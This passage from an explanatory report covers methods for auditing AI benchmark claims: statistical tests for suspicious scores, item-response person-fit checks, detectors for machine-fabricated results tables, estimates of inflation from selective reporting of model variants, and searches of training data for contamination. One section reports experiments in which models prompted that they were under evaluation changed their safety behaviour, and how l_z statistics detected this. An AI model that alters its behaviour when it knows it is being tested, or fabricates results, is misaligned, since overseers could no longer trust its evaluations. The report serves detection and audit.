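| 68% always right, 28% always wrong, 4% even chance | 0.7 points |
| 70% always right, 30% always wrong | 0 |

A tiny spread is therefore not suspicious by itself, but a spread well above 3.3 points needs another cause. If five runs give 62.1%, 66.2%, 70.2%, 74.2% and 78.3%, their standard deviation is 6.4 points. A chi-square test can check whether this is too large. It multiplies the observed variance by 4 (the number of runs minus one), divides by the maximum variance and compares the result, 15.5, with a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. Even a model with the maximum variance would produce a spread this large in only about one in 260 sets of five runs.

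The most likely causes are mundane, such as a prompt changed between runs or a server failure that spoiled a block of answers at once. Such a failure breaks the assumption that each item's result is independent of the others. The test also has little power with few runs. At a 5% false-positive rate, five runs on this benchmark must have a standard deviation above 5.0 points to be flagged.

Per-item records can also be used to test for too little variation. If they show that 40 answers flip at random from run to run, the total should vary by about three questions. The chance of five identical totals would then be roughly 1 in 9,000, so finding them would suggest that someone may have edited the marks to reach a target.

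Investigators can adapt Simonsohn's test to error bars. A standard deviation calculated from five runs is a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.32 points for every model in a table, each estimate has only about a 7% chance of landing between 0.31 and 0.33, so ten in a row would be extremely unlikely. But many developers report a standard error calculated from the score and the number of items, which barely changes from model to model. On 500 items, it is 2.05 points at a score of 70% and 1.91 at 76%. An investigator therefore has to find out what the error bars measure before treating their similarity as suspicious.

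### Predicting one score from the others

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on similar ones, so an analyst can predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. A large positive residual (the actual score minus the prediction) could mean contamination, fabrication or a setup the developer tuned for that test.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests a whole group of models this way. It predicts scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, using the equation

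logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the competition, otherwise 0).

The logit of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. All the models are newer than MATH-500, but only those released after the AIME competition could have trained on its questions. A positive γ would mean that these later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible.

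*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) supports the basic idea with a simulation. It inflated 30% of the models' scores on one test by a fifth of the score range, which made that test harder to predict from the others. A selection rule that favours unpredictable tests then ranked it at a median of 10th, up from 57th. The inflation was large and uniform, and real leaks would be patchier.

Neither work shows that a residual can identify a single dishonest claim. Suppose predictions are typically off by five points and one model beats its prediction by 12. Among 90 honest models with normally distributed errors, chance would produce 0.7 such results on average. Honest specialisation, such as training mainly for mathematics, also leaves large residuals. And a model with inflated scores on every benchmark may have no unusual residual.

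### Methods from exam-cheating research

Examiners have long looked for copied answers. *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations* (2015) counts the answers that each pair of candidates has in common. In one real exam, the outliers were three students from the same centre with almost identical scores and identical overlaps. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014) cites more refined measures, including the K-index, which counts matching wrong answers. These are stronger evidence of copying than matching right answers, because good students agree on the right answers anyway.

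A copying index could expose a developer who takes another model's per-item record, changes some of the marks and publishes it as new. Two models that each get 70% of 198 four-option questions right, and err independently and at random, should give the same wrong answer on about six questions. Real models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so they will share more wrong answers than that even without copying. A suspect pair therefore has to be compared with other pairs of models.

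*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides such a baseline for safety benchmarks, which test behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Among 134 models, the marks of every pair differed on at least 284 of about 5,000 items. A supposedly new model whose marks differed from another's on only 50 items would stand out, though it might be the same model under a second name. The researchers also re-ran 500 items on 16 hosted models and matched the answers to earlier records, correctly identifying 13 of 14 distinct models.

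The accuracy of a copying test depends on its assumptions about how honest people behave. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes a detector for students who copy from AI assistants. Based on teachers' estimates of how honest students answer, it would wrongly flag fewer than 0.08% of them. Under a more cautious assumption, that upper limit rises to about 2%. To catch 95% of copying from GPT-5.4, which it was not designed to detect, it would have to flag about a quarter of honest students.

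Person-fit statistics can be calculated from one examinee's marks alone. They measure whether the examinee is missing easy questions while solving hard ones. For example, a test might have five questions that a model should get right 90% of the time and five that it should get right 10% of the time. Solving only the easy five gives the same 50% score as solving only the hard five, but the probability of the first result is 35% and that of the second is one in ten billion.

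The usual statistic, l_z, starts from item response theory, which estimates an ability θ for each examinee and a difficulty b and discrimination a for each item. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

These probabilities give the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern of marks. Subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A very negative l_z is a warning sign. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that because θ is itself an estimate, l_z does not follow the standard normal distribution that many users assume, so cut-offs from a normal table give the wrong false-positive rate.

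Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the cut-off at the lowest 10% of 171 real models. They then used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models changed their behaviour only on some items, l_z flagged 80–100% of runs. When they changed it on all items, l_z flagged 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different θ. Comparing θ with the model's earlier value caught 84% of those runs.

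The experiment concerned deliberately altered safety behaviour, and contamination may be harder to detect. A weak model that has memorised a few hard questions should have an unusual pattern of answers, but one that has memorised the whole test will look like a strong model. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied person-fit to medical benchmarks and found that flags were most common among weak models, often after unexpected successes on very hard items. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would produce the same pattern without any contamination.

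In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to 18 leading models and searched for marks on single answers that were far from the predicted ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was above 0.995 for contamination they had injected into right-or-wrong marks. That figure depends on a reference fitted to clean data, which an outsider with only the contaminated results doesn't have.

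A third exam method, differential item functioning, tests whether an item is easier for one group of examinees than for another group of equal ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this on models, grouping them by whether they were recent enough to have seen a benchmark, but it mostly failed. In a dataset of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean control. In a dataset of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak, and the sign of the estimated effect on GSM8K depended on how they weighted the items.

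Comparing each model's scores on the original questions and on paraphrases worked better. This method flagged 62–75% of the models known to have trained on the original test questions, and neither of the two controls. With so few controls, the false-positive rate is almost unknown. The method also missed every model trained on the paraphrases.

### Classifiers for machine-fabricated papers

A classifier can learn the differences between real and fabricated papers from examples, without anyone choosing a pattern to test for. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained classifiers on tables from natural language processing (NLP) papers. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers and had GPT-4o fabricate 976 more. For each fabricated paper, they gave GPT-4o abstracts of related papers and a template of the standard sections, and asked for a complete paper with results tables, although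 no experiments had been run. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables did only moderately better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.66.

The best classifier reached 0.987 on other papers from the same collection. It used three kinds of features:

- the shape of the table, such as the number of rows and columns and the share of cells with numbers;
- regularities in the numbers, such as repeated values, sorted columns and decimal places;
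- the mismatch between how predictable a language model finds the numbers and how predictable it finds the headings and labels around them.

GPT-4o's fabricated tables were more regular than human ones. On average, 42% of their columns rose or fell without interruption, compared with 19% in human tables, and the most common value filled 20% of numeric entries, compared with 11%. Human tables more often contained a number equal to the difference between two others in the same row, as a reported improvement would be.

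Huang and colleagues present the mismatch as their key feature, but other features performed better in their own comparisons. The mismatch alone reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.79, depending on which language model scored the tables, while table shape alone reached 0.963 and digit and precision features reached 0.950. Some of the method's success may therefore come from the layout GPT-4o produced when it followed the template, and a fabricator could easily change that layout.

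The second test set, labeled out of domain, contained 203 human papers and 197 written by the newer GPT-5.2. AUROC fell to 0.883. The field was still NLP, so the main change was the model that wrote the fakes. A drop of this size is common. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that detectors of AI-written text lose 0.05 to 0.30 AUROC when tested on a different collection from the one used in training. Detection fell much more than the AUROC suggests. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers, the classifier caught 93% of GPT-4o's fakes but only 22% of GPT-5.2's, or about 43 papers. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 203 human papers.

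Huang and colleagues also ran the classifier on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and it flagged 17. If these papers resembled the human-written papers used to set the threshold, we would expect about 73 false positives, so we can't use the count to estimate how common fabrication is. Huang and colleagues recommend using the flags only to choose papers for manual review.

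The training data also confound fabrication with authorship, since every fabricated paper came from an AI model and every genuine one from human authors. The classifier was never given real results that an AI system had measured and written up, or the more ordinary case of a researcher who runs real experiments and changes one number in the table.

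## Estimating how much a score owes to selective reporting

Selectively reported scores are still real, so the checks for impossible or overly regular numbers will usually not detect the selection. An outsider can estimate how much choosing which scores to publish could have raised the reported score by chance, then check whether a claimed lead is larger.

### Methods for publication bias

Psychologists have a similar problem with studies that stay unpublished because they found no significant effect. Robert Rosenthal described the extreme case in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). Even if no effect in a field were real, journals could fill with the 5% of studies that were significant by chance, while the other 95% sat in file drawers.

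Rosenthal proposed calculating how many unpublished null results it would take to cancel a published finding. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, give the formula for this file-drawer number, also called the fail-safe number. If k published studies have test statistics Z₁ to Zₖ (each effect divided by its standard error), it is

N = (Z₁ + … + Zₖ)² / Z_α² − k,

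where Z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias is unlikely to be a problem if N is above 5k + 10.

The formula assumes that the hidden studies average zero. *Publication Bias and File-drawer Problem* (2008) repeats several statisticians' earlier objection that this assumption conflicts with the definition of publication bias. If there is no real effect and journals publish only significant positive results, the rest must average below zero. For example, if journals publish only results with Z above 1.645, ten published studies would have an average Z of about 2.06, which gives N = 147, far above Rosenthal's threshold of 60. But the hidden studies would average −0.11, so 62 of them would be enough to cancel the finding, and there would be about 190.

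Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, in *P-Curve*, looked only at the significant p-values. If there is no effect and researchers have only left out nonsignificant results, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly. A real effect produces more very low values, such as 0.01, than values just under 0.05. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against the tests built on this idea, partly because the tests are not monotonic, so stronger evidence in one study can weaken the combined result. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepts that p-curve can have the properties they object to, but disputes that those properties matter in practice.

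When a trial is in a public registry, medical reviewers can use a more direct method, comparing the outcomes the researchers registered in advance with the ones they reported.

All of these methods need changes before they can be applied to benchmark claims. Developers rarely report p-values and almost never register a plan. Also, a psychologist's hidden studies are usually separate experiments on different people, while a developer's hidden results often come from closely related models answering the same questions. Those models make many of the same mistakes, which changes how much a developer can gain by choosing among them.

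### The best of many variants

Suppose a developer trains k equally good variants of a model, tests each on the same benchmark and publishes the highest score. The expected inflation is

mₖ × √(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The factor mₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and about 2.0 for 27. The correlation between the errors in two variants' scores is ρ. A high correlation reduces the inflation, because errors shared by all the variants don't change which one scores highest. The last factor is the standard error of a single score.

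The table gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for variants with a true accuracy of 70% on a benchmark of 500 items.

| Variants tested | Independent errors | Correlation 0.56 | Correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The first few variants matter most. Going from one to ten independent variants adds 3.2 points, and the next 90 add only 2.0.

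In practice, variants differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer partly selects for a better model. If the variants' true accuracies vary as much as the errors in their scores, half of the winner's expected lead over the average variant is real. With 27 variants and independent errors, the winner would score about 5.8 points above average, and 2.9 of those points would be due to luck.

Running the benchmark again removes only some of this luck. A new run corrects for run-to-run variation in a model's answers. But a variant may also have won because the 500 questions happened to suit it, and they will suit it just as well the next time. An independent reproduction can therefore confirm an inflated score unless it uses new questions.

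### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence of selection on a public leaderboard comes from Singh and colleagues, who found 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They combined records of about 2 million battles (votes between two anonymous answers), covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private variants, they scraped about 5,800 battles in early 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. The counts could be wrong if a model's answer gave the wrong maker, but they regard their totals as conservative. They attributed ten variants to Google and none to academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard.

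The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of D points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time.

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests many variants with an average score of 1200 and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. These figures can't both come from the same spread of scores, since the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread was an arbitrary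 choice, so the simulation can't show how much real developers gained.

The experiments on the live site are better evidence. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one of their own models without telling the Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

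LMArena replies, correctly, that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. LMArena itself estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, with no ties, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. Luck therefore adds much less than 100 points, but it still affects rankings on a leaderboard where a 17-point difference can mean a drop of five places.

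LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. New votes do remove the part that comes from luck, because they act like new questions. But the developer keeps the other benefits of private testing, such as learning what voters like and collecting their prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not measure gains on the Arena itself. LMArena's operators, according to the news site The Decoder, consider it a good thing if testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people, though a buyer who takes the score as a measure of general ability may disagree.

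The two sides also dispute whether the testing was fair. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere, which employs several of the study's authors, test nine in early 2025. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that few developers knew this, since they found no private tests from universities. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

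LMArena promised in 2025 to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the broader rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of any model that the developer first tested anonymously is preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. But developers can still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on variants, for example three at a time, and for permanent publication of every result. The 2026 policy includes neither, so readers still can't see how many other variants a developer tested before choosing which one to release.

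### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customised for human preference. The Arena released more than 2,000 of its battles for public review and added the downloadable version of Maverick as a separate entry. Its current policy requires developers who want a score at early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will publish.

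Yann LeCun later said that Meta used different models for different benchmarks, which fits this episode, but he may not have known the details first-hand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said this in an interview as he left Meta for his own start-up, and that he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, from the aggregator Particle.news, mentions that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier attributed failures to replicate the scores to differences between cloud services. Those differences could explain some gaps between runs of the same model, but not the customised Arena entry. LeCun's word is the main evidence that Meta also switched models for the other benchmarks, but Epoch AI's test of the released Maverick on GPQA Diamond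 came close to Meta's published score.

Picking the best variant separately for each benchmark inflates an average score much more than picking one variant for all of them. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants with independent errors and reports ten benchmarks of 500 items each. Reporting the single variant with the best average makes that average about 1.3 points too high, because good and bad luck partly cancel across benchmarks. With the best variant chosen for each benchmark, the average is about 4.1 points too high.

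### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

An outsider usually doesn't know how many variants there were or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, the statisticians Chen Yang and Jun Chen return to Rosenthal's idea and ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead statistically insignificant.

Their null hypothesis is that none of the developer's k variants is truly better than a named rival:

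max(μ₁, …, μₖ) ≤ μ_rival.

The published lead M is the highest variant's score minus the rival's. Under the null hypothesis, a large lead is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen use that case. They scale all scores to have a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the lead exceeds some value m is then

Pr(M > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))^k].

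Here ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. G is the luck that all the variants' leads share, including the rival's luck. It has mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b, where ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. For a fixed G, the rest of each variant's luck is independent of the others'. The term with Φ is the probability that one variant's lead stays below m, and its kth power is the probability that all k leads do. Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that at least one lead exceeds m, and the formula averages this over G. Statisticians call it a one-factor formula because a single shared variable accounts for the correlation.

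Yang and Chen then assume a minimum correlation and find the largest k for which the lead is still significant at the 5% level. They repeat this for every possible minimum to get a sensitivity curve. Their main example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average on six benchmarks. The model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors.

| Assumption about the hidden variants | Number the lead can withstand |
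|---|---|
| None (Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by k) | 11 |
| Every pair correlates at 0.42 or more | 13 |
| Every pair correlates at 0.56 or more | 17 |

To withstand 27 variants, the lead would need a correlation of at least 0.689. These figures treat the standard error and the correlation with the rival as known, although Yang and Chen had to estimate both from the winner's own results. When the uncertainty in those estimates is included, the lead withstands only eight variants at a correlation of 0.56, and it would need a correlation of 0.849 to withstand 27. None of these numbers is an estimate of how many variants the developer tested. The 27 comes from Meta's tests on a different leaderboard.

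The assumption must be about the least similar pair, because an average can hide an unusual variant. A family of 20 near-copies and one very different model has a high average correlation, but the different model still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

### Which correlation to use

A natural way to measure the correlation is to pool all the benchmark items and see how often two models are right or wrong together. Yang and Chen show that this can give badly wrong answers when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks of different sizes. They trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks:

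- MMLU, a set of exam questions, has 14,042 items, and the variants' results on it correlated at 0.94.
- GSM8K has only 1,319 items, and the correlation was 0.40.

Pooling the items gives a correlation of 0.90, because most of them come from MMLU. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmark scores equally, and the score on GSM8K, the smaller test, is much noisier. GSM8K therefore accounts for about 91% of the variance in the average, and the correlation between the average scores is only 0.46. By the formula for the best of k variants, the inflation at 0.90 is less than half of what it is at 0.46, so an auditor who used the pooled figure would greatly underestimate how much of a lead could be due to luck.

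The lower figure can also be wrong, because it is calculated as if the MMLU questions were independent draws, although they are grouped into 57 subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation between the average scores rose to 0.92. The lower figure applies when generalising to more questions from the same subjects, and 0.92 applies when generalising to new subjects.

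The 0.56 in these examples comes from a study of 12 families of related public models, in which the lowest correlation between the ranked scores of any two members was 0.565. Yang and Chen stress that this figure guarantees nothing about a private family. Some of the families they trained themselves had correlations as low as 0.42.

### How many published leads have support

The hidden variants mattered less than ordinary noise on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Yang and Chen tested 394 claims that one model was better than another developer's model ranked next to it. Even without any correction for selection, 391 of these claims lacked statistical support. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. These claims would provide almost no significant p-values for a p-curve.

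Assuming 27 hidden variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56, two of the three remaining claims fail the one-factor test. The test can't be used for the third because the rival is so similar to the winner that the formula doesn't apply at that correlation. This third claim, with a lead of 3.26 standard errors, passes the Bonferroni correction. On the second version of the leaderboard, a fourth-placed model with a lead of 3.01 standard errors passes under every adjustment.

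The 391 rankings could still be correct. When hundreds of models share a leaderboard, neighbours are bound to have similar scores, and a model 100 places higher may well be better. Checking the ordinary standard error first shows which leads are significant, and only those need a sensitivity curve.

The method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. A frontier developer may instead test a model, study its failures and train the next variant to do better on the same benchmark. Yang and Chen state that their guarantee does not cover this case.

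### Choosing the benchmarks

Developers can also choose which tests to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice could improve a method's apparent performance in a field where most papers use only three to six datasets. They used 13 datasets to test 13 methods for predicting series such as prices or road traffic, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

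With four datasets, six of the 13 methods could be presented as the best and ten as one of the top three. With three datasets, seven could be presented as the best and 12 as one of the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a winner by about 40%, but ten methods could still reach the top three. Informer, a deep learning method, placed anywhere from first to last on single datasets, but it could come first on a selection of up to five.

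These are worst cases, because they show what the most biased selection could achieve, not what researchers do. Language models may also leave less room for selective reporting, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on similar ones. An outsider can apply the same method to any group of models with scores on many benchmarks. It is a warning sign if the developer's selection is one of very few that put its model first, though there could be an innocent reason, such as including a test designed for the model's intended use.

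### Choosing the rivals and the settings

A new model also looks better beside weak rivals. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with their new models in one week of September 2026. Many of the rivals' scores came from other companies' announcements or public leaderboards, although the tables looked as if each company had tested all the models itself. Marie traced some of these scores through repeated numbers. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables contained the same run of four scores for rival models (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3).

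A company can tune the setup for its own model while taking rivals' scores from older or less careful tests, though reusing a published score can be fairer than running a rival's model badly. Comparing several companies' tables can reveal such differences in testing without any new runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Meta reported a lower score for its rival on one test but a much higher one on the other, which suggests different setups more than a consistent attempt to make the rival look weak.

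Academic researchers often test models that are already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used an AI model to extract details from 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. They compared the tested models with the best one available at the time, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

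That figure depends partly on guesses, because most papers do not state when the researchers ran their tests. Among the 746 that did and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may also be more careful about which model they test, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures. Gringras and Salahshoor don't accuse anyone of choosing weak models on purpose, since cost or slow publication could explain much of the lag. The effect on readers is similar whether or not the choice was deliberate, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Testing older models makes AI look worse than it is in these papers, but it would flatter a researcher who compared a new method with an outdated model.

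Seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) and other settings give a developer more chances to get a high score. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues showing that the ranking of models on mathematics can change with the seed, prompt format, sampling settings and even hardware. If a model's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, publishing the best of five runs adds about 1.9 points on average. Running the model again with a different seed would remove this gain, but not the gain from choosing a variant that happens to suit the questions. Changes to the agent software can matter more. Marie cites a gain of 10.7 percentage points that the SWE-agent researchers achieved by changing the software while still using GPT-4 Turbo.

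### What disclosure would make selection visible

If a developer published every result from every variant, benchmark and setup, there would be nothing to estimate. Yang and Chen propose a more limited disclosure, in which leaderboards request the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing benchmark results, then publish a sensitivity curve beside the score. They add that a declared number alone proves little. A leaderboard can check the number against its own logs if the tests took place there, as on the Arena. But a developer can test any number of variants on a public benchmark such as GPQA Diamond using its own machines, and no operator will have a record of those tests.

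Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting evaluation setups. They want papers to report details including the exact model version, the test date, the prompts, the tools and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Only 18% of the papers whose full text they could analyse stated the date, and only 21% of those that tested reasoning models disclosed the mode. A table of rivals' scores should also give each score's source and setup, because scores on the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable.

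Gringras and Salahshoor registered the methods for their own audit in advance and keep a list of departures from the plan. Readers can see, for example, that they meant to extract the data with GPT-5.4-mini but switched to a cheaper DeepSeek model, and can ask whether this affected the results. Without a public plan, nobody outside the project would know about the switch.

A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing a variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. With a 500-item benchmark, it could pick the best of 27 variants on 250 items and publish the winner's score on the other 250. The choice would not inflate that score, but the standard error would be 2.9 points instead of 2.05. Readers would still have to trust that the developer had not looked at the second half before choosing, unless someone else held those questions.

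## Finding test questions in training data

Developers can choose a model variant using one half of a benchmark and report its score on the other half, but that score can still be inflated if both halves were in the training data. If the developers publish the training data, anyone can search it for the test questions. Otherwise, investigators have to judge from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on them.

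### Searching open data for matching text

The usual method is to search for long strings of characters that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. The main difficulty is the size of the data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text. It uses the FM-index, a compressed index that biologists use to search DNA sequences. The index is 44% of the size of the text, compared with 2 to 29 times the size of the text for earlier engines of this kind. The engine can count the occurrences of a 1,000-character string in under half a minute.

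To check a benchmark question, the program takes a 50-character string starting at each word and calculates

η = (strings that occur at least once in the training data) / (all strings in the question).

Xu and colleagues call a question clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is between 20% and 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. They searched for up to 1,000 items from each of 24 benchmarks. The table shows the share of dirty items for some of these benchmarks in two training datasets and one raw web crawl.

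| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| GPQA (all 448 questions) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

For reading tests, the program searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so its high figure shows that the passages are in the data, but not necessarily the questions. GPQA's 0.9% is four questions. Such questions can get onto the web when papers and blog posts quote them as examples.

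An AI judge then sorted the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, 83% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, and 11% appeared without the answer. About 1% were false matches, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue. In the 2025 crawl, only 58% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format.

Finding a test question in a dataset is stronger evidence against a model if its developer is known to have trained on that dataset. Many developers try to filter benchmark questions out of web crawls before training, so a match in a crawl doesn't prove that the model was trained on the question. Finding no matches doesn't rule out contamination either, because the developer may have later added sources that weren't searched.

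### Why rephrasing defeats the search

The search finds only exact matches, including capitalization. A typical 400-character question has about 66 words and 58 strings to look up, and changing one word breaks about nine of those strings. That leaves η at about 84%, which still counts as dirty. Changing two widely spaced words lowers η to about 69%, and changing six lowers it below 10%, which counts as clean even though about 60 words are unchanged. A translated question has no matching strings, except perhaps for formulas.

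The study *soft contamination* searched by meaning instead. It converted the training data of the open model Olmo 3 into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It found semantic duplicates (texts with equivalent or nearly equivalent content) for every MBPP task and for 76% of a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The string search found at most 1% of MBPP in the three collections above. The two searches covered different data, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still large.

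Some of these duplicates may be coincidental, since MBPP consists of basic exercises and many textbooks and websites set the same tasks. But they still affect scores. In controlled experiments, training on duplicates raised benchmark performance by up to 22 percentage points. It also raised performance by up to 22 points on questions from the same benchmark whose duplicates the model had not seen, so much of the gain can't come from remembering particular answers. The model may have learned the benchmark's style or become better at that kind of task, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

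Contamination can also enter through data that a search of a web crawl doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues found only one dirty problem among 500 from SWE-bench in the January 2025 crawl. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported both flawed tests and training leakage, and recommended a different benchmark. The original problems and their solutions are on the code-sharing site GitHub, so developers who train models on code from there can pick them up without a web crawl.

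### The Soofi S case

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, a publicly funded open language model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) lists every source of the training data and the amount of text from each. One source was QA-base, which the team made by paraphrasing practice questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. It supplied about 0.05% of the data for the second of three training phases, the phase in which developers concentrate their best material.

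Many benchmarks have a test split and a separate training split, which developers may use for practice. Paraphrased practice questions teach a model the format of a test, and developers of other models use similar material. But GPQA has only one split, which contains all its test questions and has the default label "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face. The program that assembled QA-base chose splits by name, so it paraphrased the GPQA test questions, including the Diamond set, and added them to QA-base in English and machine-translated German.

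People outside the project found the questions in the published dataset shortly after the release. The team checked its own program and confirmed the finding. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model that tops* (2026) dates the original news to 13 July and the account of the corrected report to 24 July, so the correction took less than two weeks.

By then, the first version of the news story had already cited the contaminated score as evidence for the model. It reported that Soofi S beat Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points (about 19 questions) on GPQA Diamond, and attributed the gain to the German training recipe.

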